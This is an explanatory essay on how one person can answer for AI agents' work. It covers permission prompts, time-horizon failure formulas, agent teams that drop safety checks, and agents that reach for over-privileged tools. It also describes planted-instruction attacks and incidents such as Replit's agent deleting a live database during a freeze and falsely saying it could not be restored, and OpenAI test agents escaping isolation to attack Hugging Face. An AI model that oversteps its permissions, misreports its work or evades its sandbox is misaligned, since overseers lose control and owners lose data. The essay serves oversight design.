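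Software could instead learn a person's rules from what she has approved before. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, propose studying what influences users' permission decisions and building those factors into a model that decides for them. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A user who clicked "yes" all afternoon to get her work done hasn't chosen a policy, so it would be odd to hold her to one that software inferred from those clicks. If her responsibility depends on having chosen the rules, she should at least be able to read and approve them when she isn't too tired to consider them.

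Automatic review alone wouldn't save the finance archive, because the engineer has authorised the agent to move files like these to the bin. But she can add a rule that always blocks permanent deletion, and send those requests to the folder's owner. Someone in finance would then get one message a month with the folder's name, its last editor and the deadline for restoring it. They are more likely to read that message than the last of 200 prompts.

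## How long a run, and how many agents, can one person answer for?

Once software answers most permission prompts, the engineer's agent can run all night, and she could start nine more before going home, but her attention doesn't grow with the number of agents. How much she can answer for depends on how far an agent usually gets before it goes wrong and how much of its work she can check.

### Time horizons

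A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make them ten times as long in a year.

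These are hours of human work, not running time. An agent might do a day's work in forty minutes, or spend most of the night waiting for a slow server. A limit such as "finished by 6 a.m." is therefore a poor guide to how likely the agent is to fail.

Succeeding half the time isn't good enough for most jobs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how long a task can be at other success rates. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If h is the time horizon and t is the length of the task, the chance of success is

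P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

So doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of completing it. With a horizon of 27 hours, an agent completes an 8-hour task about 81% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it can do only about 4.1 hours of work between checks, and to succeed 99% of the time, about 23 minutes. If a colleague would need 30 seconds to judge each folder, the agent could judge about 490 folders between checks at the 90% rate and about 47 at the 99% rate.

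Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many steps, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If so, agents are not very good at recovering from their own mistakes.

### Why the 99% figure is a guess

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the rate change during a task:

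P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6. On that curve, agents do better than the original formula predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, but worse on shorter ones, which matter more to a careful overseer. With a horizon of 27 hours, the two versions allow very different amounts of work between checks:

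| Success rate wanted | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | Under 90 seconds |

METR's own curve has yet another shape and fits slightly better. On the data Ord discusses, it gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long as the falling-rate curve does. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

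The failure rate may appear to fall only because the hard tasks fail early. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% risk of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% risk. The average risk in the first hour is about 25%. After five hours nearly all the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk for the remaining tasks is under 3% per hour, although no single task has become safer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can't distinguish such a mixture from a rate that really falls.

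Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a run. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed matches the chance of success in one run of a task twice as long. If the rate falls, the matching task is more than twice as long, and if it rises, less than twice as long. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older of two data releases, the data suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models, including GPT-5. In the newer release, this result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The test assumes that repeated runs are independent, and the rate would also appear to rise if tasks' difficulty for an AI grew faster than the time they take humans.

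The engineer doesn't yet know whether the rate rises or falls during a run, which affects where she should put her checkpoints. If it rises because errors build on each other, she should check more often late in the run, but if it falls, an early check is worth more.

Making tasks very short may not help much either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Splitting half an hour of work into short pieces might therefore leave each piece almost as likely to fail as the whole.

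The horizon is also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, although the doubling time hardly changed. If the 27 hours were off by the same factor, the 4.1 hours between checks could be anything from 1.8 to 9.4.

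### Benchmarks and real work

All these estimates come from tasks whose answers software can check, unlike much office work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the newest models come close to METR's standard, which models clearly missed a year earlier.

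OpenAI tested its agents on its own research and found that, without help, they finish 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The constant-rate formula predicts 93% for a 3-hour task and a 27-hour horizon. The tasks and models differ, so this doesn't refute the formula, but it suggests that a 27-hour horizon is too long for this work. Under the formula, a 46% success rate at three hours implies a horizon of about 2.7 hours. An engineer whose work resembled OpenAI's would then have to check after every 24 minutes of human work, rather than every 4.1 hours, to get a 90% success rate.

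Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as the same models' horizons on OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long for Google's. His benchmark figures are converted from a general index of model ability, so the exact multiples are doubtful. But horizons do seem to be longer on benchmarks than on internal work, so an overseer shouldn't use one from a software test to decide how long an agent may sort a company's files.

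She can learn more by running the agent several times on a copy. Zhao notes that in METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. So whether an agent succeeds or fails at a particular job, it will probably do the same next time.

### What a check changes

Whether an agent succeeds at its task doesn't determine whether it causes harm. If it overlooks some duplicate files, the company just pays for them for another month. But an agent that deleted the finance archive, and so lowered the bill by 20%, would do harm and still pass any test that measured only the bill.

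Checks don't make the agent more reliable either. Under the constant-rate formula, an agent doing work that would take a person eight hours has a 19% chance of making a mistake, whether or not the engineer checks it after four hours. Her check can keep the agent from building further on a mistake, but only if she notices it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people supervising a coding agent fixed fewer than half of the hidden defects.

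The length of run she can answer for therefore depends mostly on how much harm a failure would do. If the agent succeeds on 99% of nights and runs 250 nights a year, she should expect two or three failures a year. That is tolerable if the agent moves files to a bin that she checks before anyone empties it. If the agent deletes files permanently, no realistic time limit would make that failure rate tolerable.

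Published failure rates also affect what she should have known, because they make it hard to say that a failure during a day's unattended work was a surprise.

### Watching instead of approving

People who use agents a lot seem to move away from approving every step. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code. New users automatically approved all the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from its user and the next.) The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

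Experienced users seem to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This may well be better oversight than clicking through prompts, because someone who is following the work knows what the agent is trying to do. But the numbers don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments, and some interruptions probably just added a detail the user had forgotten. People who keep using a product may also differ from those who give it up, so experience may not have changed anyone's habits.

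Watching gives the engineer control only if she can notice a problem and stop the agent before it does harm. If she checks the log every ten minutes and the agent removes one folder a second, it can remove 600 folders between checks. She can restore them if they went to the bin, which is practically as good as stopping the agent in time, but if the agent deleted them permanently, she will find out too late to save them.

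If the overseer is asleep, in a meeting or looking at another screen, an agent that needs her approval waits, but one that she has to interrupt carries on. Watching can therefore replace approval for reversible work during the day, but not for irreversible actions or for any work overnight.

Answering for agents' work also gets harder with every agent a person adds, because someone with six sessions open isn't really watching any of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once.

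### How many agents

Management researchers call the number of people one manager can manage effectively the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to agents and ask how many an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too high an error rate. They expect the number to vary with the work. A manager can cover more workers if the work is routine and mistakes do little harm, but sensitive work needs closer and more expensive oversight.

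Robotics researchers have a formula for a similar problem, in which one person controls several robots. It gives the fan-out, the largest number of robots that one operator can keep working:

N = U/A + 1

U, the unattended time, is how long a robot can be left alone before its work gets unacceptably bad. A, the attention time, is how long the operator needs to set it right and send it off again. If an agent can work alone for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can run U/A + 1 = 45/5 + 1 = 10 agents. While she deals with one, the other nine are working. A full round of ten takes her 50 minutes, so she gets back to the first just as it needs her again.

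This is an upper limit. The formula assumes that agents need help one at a time, but in practice three might need it at once. At the limit, the engineer would never have a free minute. She would also need time to remember what each agent was doing. If that takes three minutes, her attention time rises to eight minutes and the limit falls to six agents. The formula also ignores connections between agents. Ten agents running on the same model may misread an instruction in the same way, and two agents may work on the same folder.

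The formula's main limitation is that it measures how busy the overseer is, not how much she understands. By the formula, someone who approved everything after a five-second look could run hundreds of agents, because her attention time would be so short. For the formula to show how many agents she can answer for, U has to be the longest stretch after which she could still undo the damage, and A has to be the time a proper review takes.

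The time horizon gives a rough estimate of U. For 90% success, the constant-rate formula allowed 4.1 hours of human work, which an agent working ten times as fast as a person would finish in about 25 minutes. If the engineer needs twenty minutes to review that work, she can run two agents. A five-minute review would let her run five, but it is hard to see how anyone could review four hours of human work in that time.

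An overseer who can comfortably manage ten agents would still have to review 96 pieces of work in an eight-hour day if each agent delivered one every 50 minutes. If the agents succeeded 90% of the time, nine or ten of those pieces would be faulty. If she noticed as small a share of the defects as the people in Dissanayake's experiment, she would let about six faulty pieces through.

The safest arrangement is to make each agent stop when its time is up and wait for its overseer, however long that takes. If she oversees too many agents, they sit idle instead of running unsupervised, so the work slows but she keeps control. At some point, extra agents aren't worth having. Tomašev and colleagues add that for high-consequence work, monitoring an agent may cost so much that delegating to a person is cheaper.

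### Chains of agents

An agent can also hand work to other agents, which the engineer may never deal with. Suppose she asks a coordinating agent to remove data that nobody uses. It tells a second agent to list the folders that nobody has opened for a year, and the second tells a third to move everything on the list to the bin. The second and third agents both follow their instructions, but the coordinating agent has replaced "nobody uses it" with "nobody has opened it for a year", so the finance archive is binned even though it is still needed.

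Tomašev and colleagues borrow another idea from management research, the zone of indifference, which is the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Current agents have a wide zone of indifference because they tend to comply unless an instruction breaks a clear rule, so a small misunderstanding at the top can be passed down through many agents. When a request is permitted but unclear in context, the researchers want agents to question it or ask a human to confirm it. This may be difficult, since agents often don't challenge whoever gives them instructions.

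Attenuation ensures that no agent in the chain has more authority than the one above it, but it doesn't determine who answers for the result. The engineer didn't know the third agent existed. Each agent's supplier can say that its product followed instructions. Tomašev and colleagues call this an accountability vacuum, a responsibility gap that grows as the chain gets longer.

A partial remedy is for each agent to check the agents directly below it and send a signed report upwards. The engineer then reads one report from the coordinator instead of thirty logs, and an investigator can use the signatures to find out which agent vouched for what. Ibrahim and Li similarly want every agent to have its own identity and never pass as its user, so that the record shows whether a person, an agent or a sub-agent acted.

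A signature proves who sent a report but not that it is true. The engineer also has to trust the coordinator to supervise well, which is a different skill from sorting files. Problems can also get lost on the way up. If each of three levels passes on 80% of the problems it should report, only about half of those at the bottom reach her.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks" at certain points in a chain of agents. At each one, either an agent's provider accepts liability for everything that agent and its helpers do from then on, or the agent stops and asks the human principal for fresh authority. Irreversible tasks need stricter firebreaks than reversible ones.

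Suppose the storage agent wants to use an outside archiving company's agent, which uses helpers of its own. If the archiving company accepts liability, the engineer's company knows whom to sue if a file is lost, without having to find out which helper lost it. If the archiving company refuses, as many suppliers presumably would for a cheap service, the storage agent must wait for the engineer to review the arrangement. She would get perhaps one such request a week, and each would require a real decision.

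The two options affect responsibility differently. If the provider accepts liability, someone will pay, but the engineer may still be to blame for sending the company's only copy of something to a stranger. Asking her for fresh authority keeps her informed and lets her refuse, provided that the request explains what has changed since she set the task.

### Diffused responsibility in agent teams

Psychologists call it "diffusion of responsibility" when bystanders each leave it to someone else to help. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar happens in teams of agents. They gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

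In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to either exceed the budget or let more patients die. In a second task, a program had to recommend news articles that attract many views but contain little misinformation, and again it couldn't meet both goals.

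Teams usually chose less safety than a single agent did:

| Model | Sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent | Recommended articles free of misinformation, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
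| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

The most capable model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So an engineer can't predict how her team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on a different job.

To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts of each run. In the sepsis task, coders on teams mostly kept to the part they had been given. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Averaged across all the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. In the news task, the behaviours explained much less of the gap.

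The researchers tried several obvious remedies that didn't work reliably: a group chat, having agents review each other's work, reviews focused on safety, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Teams did best when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and one coder became the safety lead, with the power to change any file. With both measures, teams came close to the single agent or surpassed it on nearly every model and task. The document alone helped a little, apparently by making the agents more cautious rather than by making them check more.

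A third set of tests, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, gave similar results. Some requests were ethically dubious, such as those for help avoiding sanctions. A team of Opus 4.1 agents with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single Opus 4.1 agent.

The study covers only Anthropic's models, and its software tasks force a choice between safety and cost, so it can't show how often teams cause harm in ordinary work. Even so, its main lesson for a principal is that splitting up a job can remove a precaution that a single agent would have taken without being asked. Appointing a safety lead doesn't make that agent responsible in any sense that matters for blame. The principal decides how to organise the team, so leaving out a cheap precaution she knows about is her own omission.

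### The engineer's batches

Suppose the engineer has 2,000 folders to sort, and a colleague would need two minutes for each. That is 67 hours of human work, and under the constant-rate formula an agent has an 18% chance of finishing without failing. If she divides the job into 17 batches of about four hours each, the overall odds stay the same, and one or two batches will probably contain a serious mistake. But she can now check each batch before the agents build on it.

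At 15 minutes a batch, her review takes a little over four hours. Twenty agents would finish the sorting sooner but wouldn't shorten the review, so she runs two and lets finished batches wait. A third agent, the safety lead, looks up who last edited each folder, checks whether staff, customers, auditors or courts might want it, and can take any folder off the list.

If the safety lead finds that someone in finance last edited the archive, it can hold the folder back and flag it for the engineer. If it misses this, she probably will too, because she has 15 minutes for about 120 folders, or seven or eight seconds each.

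## Do the limits hold in practice?

The engineer has seven or eight seconds for each folder, so she depends mostly on the limits she set before the run: the restricted account, the 500-gigabyte cap and the ninety-day bin. These limits protect her only if the agent's real access matches what she wrote down, and it often doesn't.

### Agents that use more power than they need

An agent often has several tools that could do the same job, some much more powerful than others. In June, Yang, Bu and colleagues tested which ones eleven models chose on 544 simulated tasks (*When Lower Privileges Suffice*, 2026). For each task, the agent had three ordinary tools and three with wider powers, such as administrator access or a way around the usual checks. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that any of the six could do the job alone, because using a powerful tool isn't wrong when the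 task requires it.

In one task, a user wanted to raise the limit on requests to a service in a test environment. A small model, Qwen3-4B, immediately used an administrator override that skipped the normal checks. It hadn't tried any of the ordinary tools.

The researchers also made the first call to each ordinary tool fail with a temporary error, while the powerful tools always worked. They counted the tasks in which an agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, another small model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

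Most of GPT-5.2's lapses followed errors. It started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. This behavior is bad for overnight work, when servers time out and nobody is there to tell the agent to wait.

The tasks were simulated, and real tools rarely all fail on the first call. But Anthropic describes similar behaviour by agents doing real work for its staff. When an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full control of the account. Auto mode, the company's software reviewer, blocked both attempts.

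Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to stop models from using powerful tools prematurely. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to refuse harmful requests. Its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of premature use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In a second model, that rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Training models specifically to avoid unnecessary use of powerful tools worked better. Three small models learned first from worked examples and then from rewards. A model earned 1 point for finishing a task with ordinary tools and 0.3 for using a powerful tool after trying all the ordinary ones, but lost 1 point for using a powerful tool sooner. Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. This is a large improvement, but a model that still uses powerful tools unnecessarily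 in more than a quarter of such tasks also needs limits outside the model.

### Labelling the powerful tools

It would take less work to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried this in October with eight models and the same 544 tasks in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). They labelled every tool with its type of access and a "privilege cost" from 1 to 10. In other runs, they either told the agent to use the least powerful tool and to retry after errors, or gave it both the labels and this instruction. As a control, they tried labels that gave only a response time.

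The cost labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while the response times didn't reduce it for any model. But Parkinson and colleagues also noticed that the original measure is too kind. It ignores an agent that tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, although every ordinary tool would have worked on the second attempt. Counting those cases changes the picture for several models:

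| Model | Used a powerful tool too early, no help | Used one at all, no help | Used one at all, with labels and instruction | Finished without one, with labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 51.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 20.0% |

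For most models, labels alone mainly delayed use of the powerful tool. In one task, Qwen3.5-397B tried all three ordinary tools, got three errors, and then used the same powerful tool it had used without labels. When it was also given the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished few tasks because it usually stopped after three errors and reported the failure. This counts against it in the last column, but the engineer would want an agent to do this overnight, because she would find a note and an untouched folder in the morning.

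All these models have newer successors, which may do better. But an agent can still ignore a label, and an attacker who can edit a tool's description can falsify the label. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using labels in addition to enforced limits, not instead of them.

### Planted instructions

An attacker can also use an agent's legitimate access to harm its owner. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built GrantBox, a closed test environment with 122 real tools for managing cloud servers, databases, email and files. They gave four models 100 legitimate requests, which needed between five and six tools on average, and planted malicious instructions for the models to encounter as they worked. Each model faced 500 attacks when it chose its steps one at a time and 500 when it made a full plan first.

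On average, 84.8% of the attacks succeeded. Planning first reduced the rate from about 91% to 79%, presumably because the agent had a plan to return to. DeepSeek-v3, however, did slightly worse when it planned. Agents sometimes asked for confirmation before destroying data, but most destructive attacks still worked.

The researchers added no defences, so these results show how little protection a model offers by itself. They don't contradict Anthropic's report that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded in auto mode, since those tests used different models and attacks and included an extra layer of checks. The results also don't measure how often agents misuse their access when nobody is attacking them.

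### People widen the limits

Users often loosen the limits themselves, sometimes without realising how far. Suppose the engineer keeps getting prompts to approve a script that counts files. The script is written in the programming language Python, so she allows her agent to run any command that starts with "python". The agent can now write a Python script that deletes files and run it without her approval.

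Many people have done much the same. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer, without asking. It also reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules like the engineer's, which in practice allow almost as much. If these are shares of all users, as they seem to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost everything. The proportion with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

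About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Skipping the checks may be harmless in a sandbox, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of these sessions ran in one.

Someone who starts a session without checks knows roughly what she has given up, but the engineer who allowed "python" may believe she has allowed only one program. Auto mode ignores such broad rules, but they stay in her settings and apply again when she switches to another mode. Her company can choose the default mode for all its staff, which at least moves that decision to someone who isn't in the middle of a task.

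### Permissions that are dangerous together

Agents' permissions can combine dangerously even if nobody loosens them, as when one agent can read payroll data and another can email outsiders. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, published in July 2026, describes how to search for less obvious combinations.

Suppose the company adds an approval agent to save its staff time. The storage agent lists the folders it wants to delete in a shared queue and can delete a folder only after approval. The approval agent reads the queue, checks finance's records and approves or rejects each request, but can't delete anything itself. Each agent's permissions look reasonable, but if the storage agent describes the finance archive as "duplicates, safe to delete", the approval agent may accept that description. The storage agent has then influenced the decision meant to restrain it, which the paper calls decision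 manipulation.

To find cases like this, the company would check three things:

1. Can one agent pass something to the other? Here the storage agent writes to a queue that the approval agent reads.
2. How far apart in the company are the things they can touch? The paper measures the distance between two actions as d = F × 2^−(2D+1). D is the depth of the smallest unit of the company that contains both, counting the whole company as 0. F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the data.
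3. Does either agent control what the other may do? Here the approval agent controls deletions.

Suppose finance and engineering are both departments of the operations division, which has a depth of 1. The storage agent writes in engineering, the approval agent reads in finance, and F is 1.75. The distance is then 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. If the company's threshold is 0.2, the link counts as a significant influence. The company then has to review it, because it leads from an agent to its own approver.

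The threshold can miss dangerous pairs of agents. If the approval agent read only engineering's records, D would be 2 and the distance about 0.05, so the company would get no warning. But the approval agent could still believe the same false description, and the deletion would be just as permanent. The distance measures how widely two agents' powers span the company, not how much damage an action does. The paper's own example is also invented, so it isn't evidence of how often such combinations occur. Whatever the distance, the engineer could reduce the risk by having the approval agent look up each folder's last editor in the storage system instead of relying on the storage agent's description.

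### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data.

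Lemkin set the freeze, but only as an instruction, and Replit determined what the agent could do. According to SaaStr, the platform used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. SaaStr admits it never imagined that the two shared a database. Lemkin could perhaps have found out, but Replit already knew. He did have one warning that his instruction wasn't working as a limit, since he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters to leave things alone.

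Lemkin blamed the tool, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, largely agreed, writing that such a deletion "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones and restricting its agent to the test database by default. SaaStr thought this was a real improvement but that users still couldn't enforce a freeze.

### Amazon's "user error"

In December 2025 an outage affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions. The Financial Times, citing four employees, attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI.

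Amazon told The Stack that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. The engineer also didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

So whoever configured the engineer's role also set the agent's scope, perhaps without thinking about agents. The words "than expected" suggest that the engineer didn't know how much the role permitted, although someone at Amazon could have looked it up. "User error" might refer to the engineer or to whoever configured the role, and Amazon doesn't say which.

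Its remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that the old arrangements were at fault as well as the user. The reviewer doesn't have to be more experienced, though. After later outages in its retail business, Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

### The PocketOS token

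PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blames the April 2026 deletion on the company's cloud provider, Railway, and on Cursor, which makes the coding tool. PocketOS had created the access token to manage web domains, and Crane complains that nothing warned the company that the token could also delete live data.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that the token covered the whole account. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the system treated the agent like any automated script with a valid token. Railway kept data for 48 hours if someone deleted it through the website, but deleted it at once if a program sent the same command.

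Several parties therefore set the scope. PocketOS created the token and left it where an agent could read it, while Railway decided what the token allowed and how quickly deletion took effect. PocketOS could have known that leaving the token there was risky. But a customer who had used only the website had good reason to expect a 48-hour delay before deletion, and Railway was best placed to know that deletions requested by programs had no such delay.

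Railway has since recovered the database, so the data loss the OECD recorded was not permanent. Railway has also extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs. Tom's Hardware interprets Railway's explanation as an admission of some fault.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI also set the limits on the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It was testing their cybersecurity skills and assumed they were isolated, but the isolation failed. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

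OpenAI was running agents with hacking skills, so it had more reason than most companies to check whether they could escape. It called the break-in a "warning shot", while California blames the company's security practices and is suing.

### Were these just failures of configuration?

Amazon's explanation is that somebody configured the access badly, and that the same thing could have happened with another tool or by hand. This is also the natural defence of fixed limits in general. On this view, the incidents are a reason to set limits properly rather than to doubt them.

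| Incident | What would have prevented it | Who could have arranged it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate test and live databases | Replit |
| Amazon | A narrower role for the engineer | Whoever managed permissions at Amazon |
| PocketOS | A token that worked only for domains | Railway, and PocketOS if Railway offered such tokens |
| Hugging Face | Isolation that worked | OpenAI |

The defence is convincing for the first three incidents, which familiar precautions would have prevented. But the person who started the agent was not necessarily at fault. Lemkin couldn't separate databases that Replit had combined, and the engineer at Amazon may not have been able to see everything her role allowed.

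Amazon is right that a person could have caused the same outage, but people and agents may use excess permissions very differently. An employee might hold an unnecessary administrator role for years and never use it, whereas many of the agents in the tests switched to a more powerful tool after two or three errors. So a company that starts using agents can't assume its old permissions are safe just because they have caused no trouble so far.

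The Hugging Face break-in is harder to dismiss as a configuration failure, because isolation was the precaution. If every escape counts as a configuration failure, no evidence could show that limits are unreliable. It would be fairer to use the term only when a competent person could have found the fault by checking before the run. The first three incidents probably meet that test. Whether the fourth does depends on what OpenAI checked, which may become clearer in court.

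None of this shows how often limits fail. Companies rarely announce that a limit stopped an agent from deleting something, so the public record consists mostly of failures.

### Testing the storage agent's limits

The engineer can test her limits before the run by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying the things it shouldn't be able to do, such as reading the backups, opening a finance file, connecting to the internet or emptying the bin. She should also remove old rules that allow whole classes of commands, and search the agent's machine for forgotten tokens. These checks might take an hour, and she would have to repeat them whenever someone changes the storage system, since a colleague can widen the agent's access without touching her settings.

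She should also delete a test file the way the agent would, by sending a command rather than clicking on a screen. If the ninety-day delay covers only deletions that people make by hand, the test file won't be in the bin. In that case, the finance archive, which she expected to be able to restore for three months, would have been permanently lost on the first night.

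## Is it fair to blame the person who approved?

Suppose the engineer goes on holiday before she runs that test. Her manager wants faster savings, so he gives the agent access to every department's folders and asks a junior colleague to approve its batches each morning. On the third morning, the colleague spends 15 minutes on a batch of 120 folders, including the finance archive, and approves it. The agent deletes the batch by command, but the ninety-day delay turns out to cover only deletions that people make by hand, so the archive is gone. The log lists the colleague as the approver.

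The company bears the loss whoever was at fault, but its managers will still want to know whom to blame. A common argument holds that wide delegation makes it unfair to blame people in the colleague's position:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they could have prevented it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
2. When an agent's scope is wide, its approver often can't foresee the harm or can't stop it.
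3. So it is often unfair to blame the approver.
4. If nobody else meets the conditions, the harm has no owner. If people blame the approver anyway, they make him a scapegoat.

If this is right, giving AI agents wide scope leads either to responsibility gaps, where no one can fairly be blamed, or to moral crumple zones, where overseers are blamed for outcomes they had little control over. A principal who wants responsible overseers would then have to delegate less.

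### Could the colleague have known?

Few philosophers would reject the first step. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that the person must be able to respond to moral reasons, which rules out small children and probably today's software. Even someone who meets all the conditions may have a justification, as when they break a promise to a friend because their mother needs urgent care, or an excuse, such as coercion or ignorance that wasn't their fault.

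The second step is true less often than it seems. The colleague had control, since the archive would still exist if he had refused the batch, but he lacked knowledge. Whether that excuses him depends on what a careful person in his place would have noticed. In Anthropic's trial, about 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. When nearly everyone misses something, missing it is weak evidence of carelessness. People can still be at fault for something common, as most drivers on a road may be speeding, but a driver can easily slow down, whereas the colleague had seven or eight seconds for a folder called "old stuff". His ignorance probably excuses him, unless his screen also showed that someone in finance had last edited the folder.

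Whether an approver can be excused depends on their workload and information at least as much as on how much the agent is allowed to do. Someone who gets six well-explained requests a day from a powerful agent may be to blame for a bad approval, while someone who gets 500 cryptic ones from a weak agent may not be.

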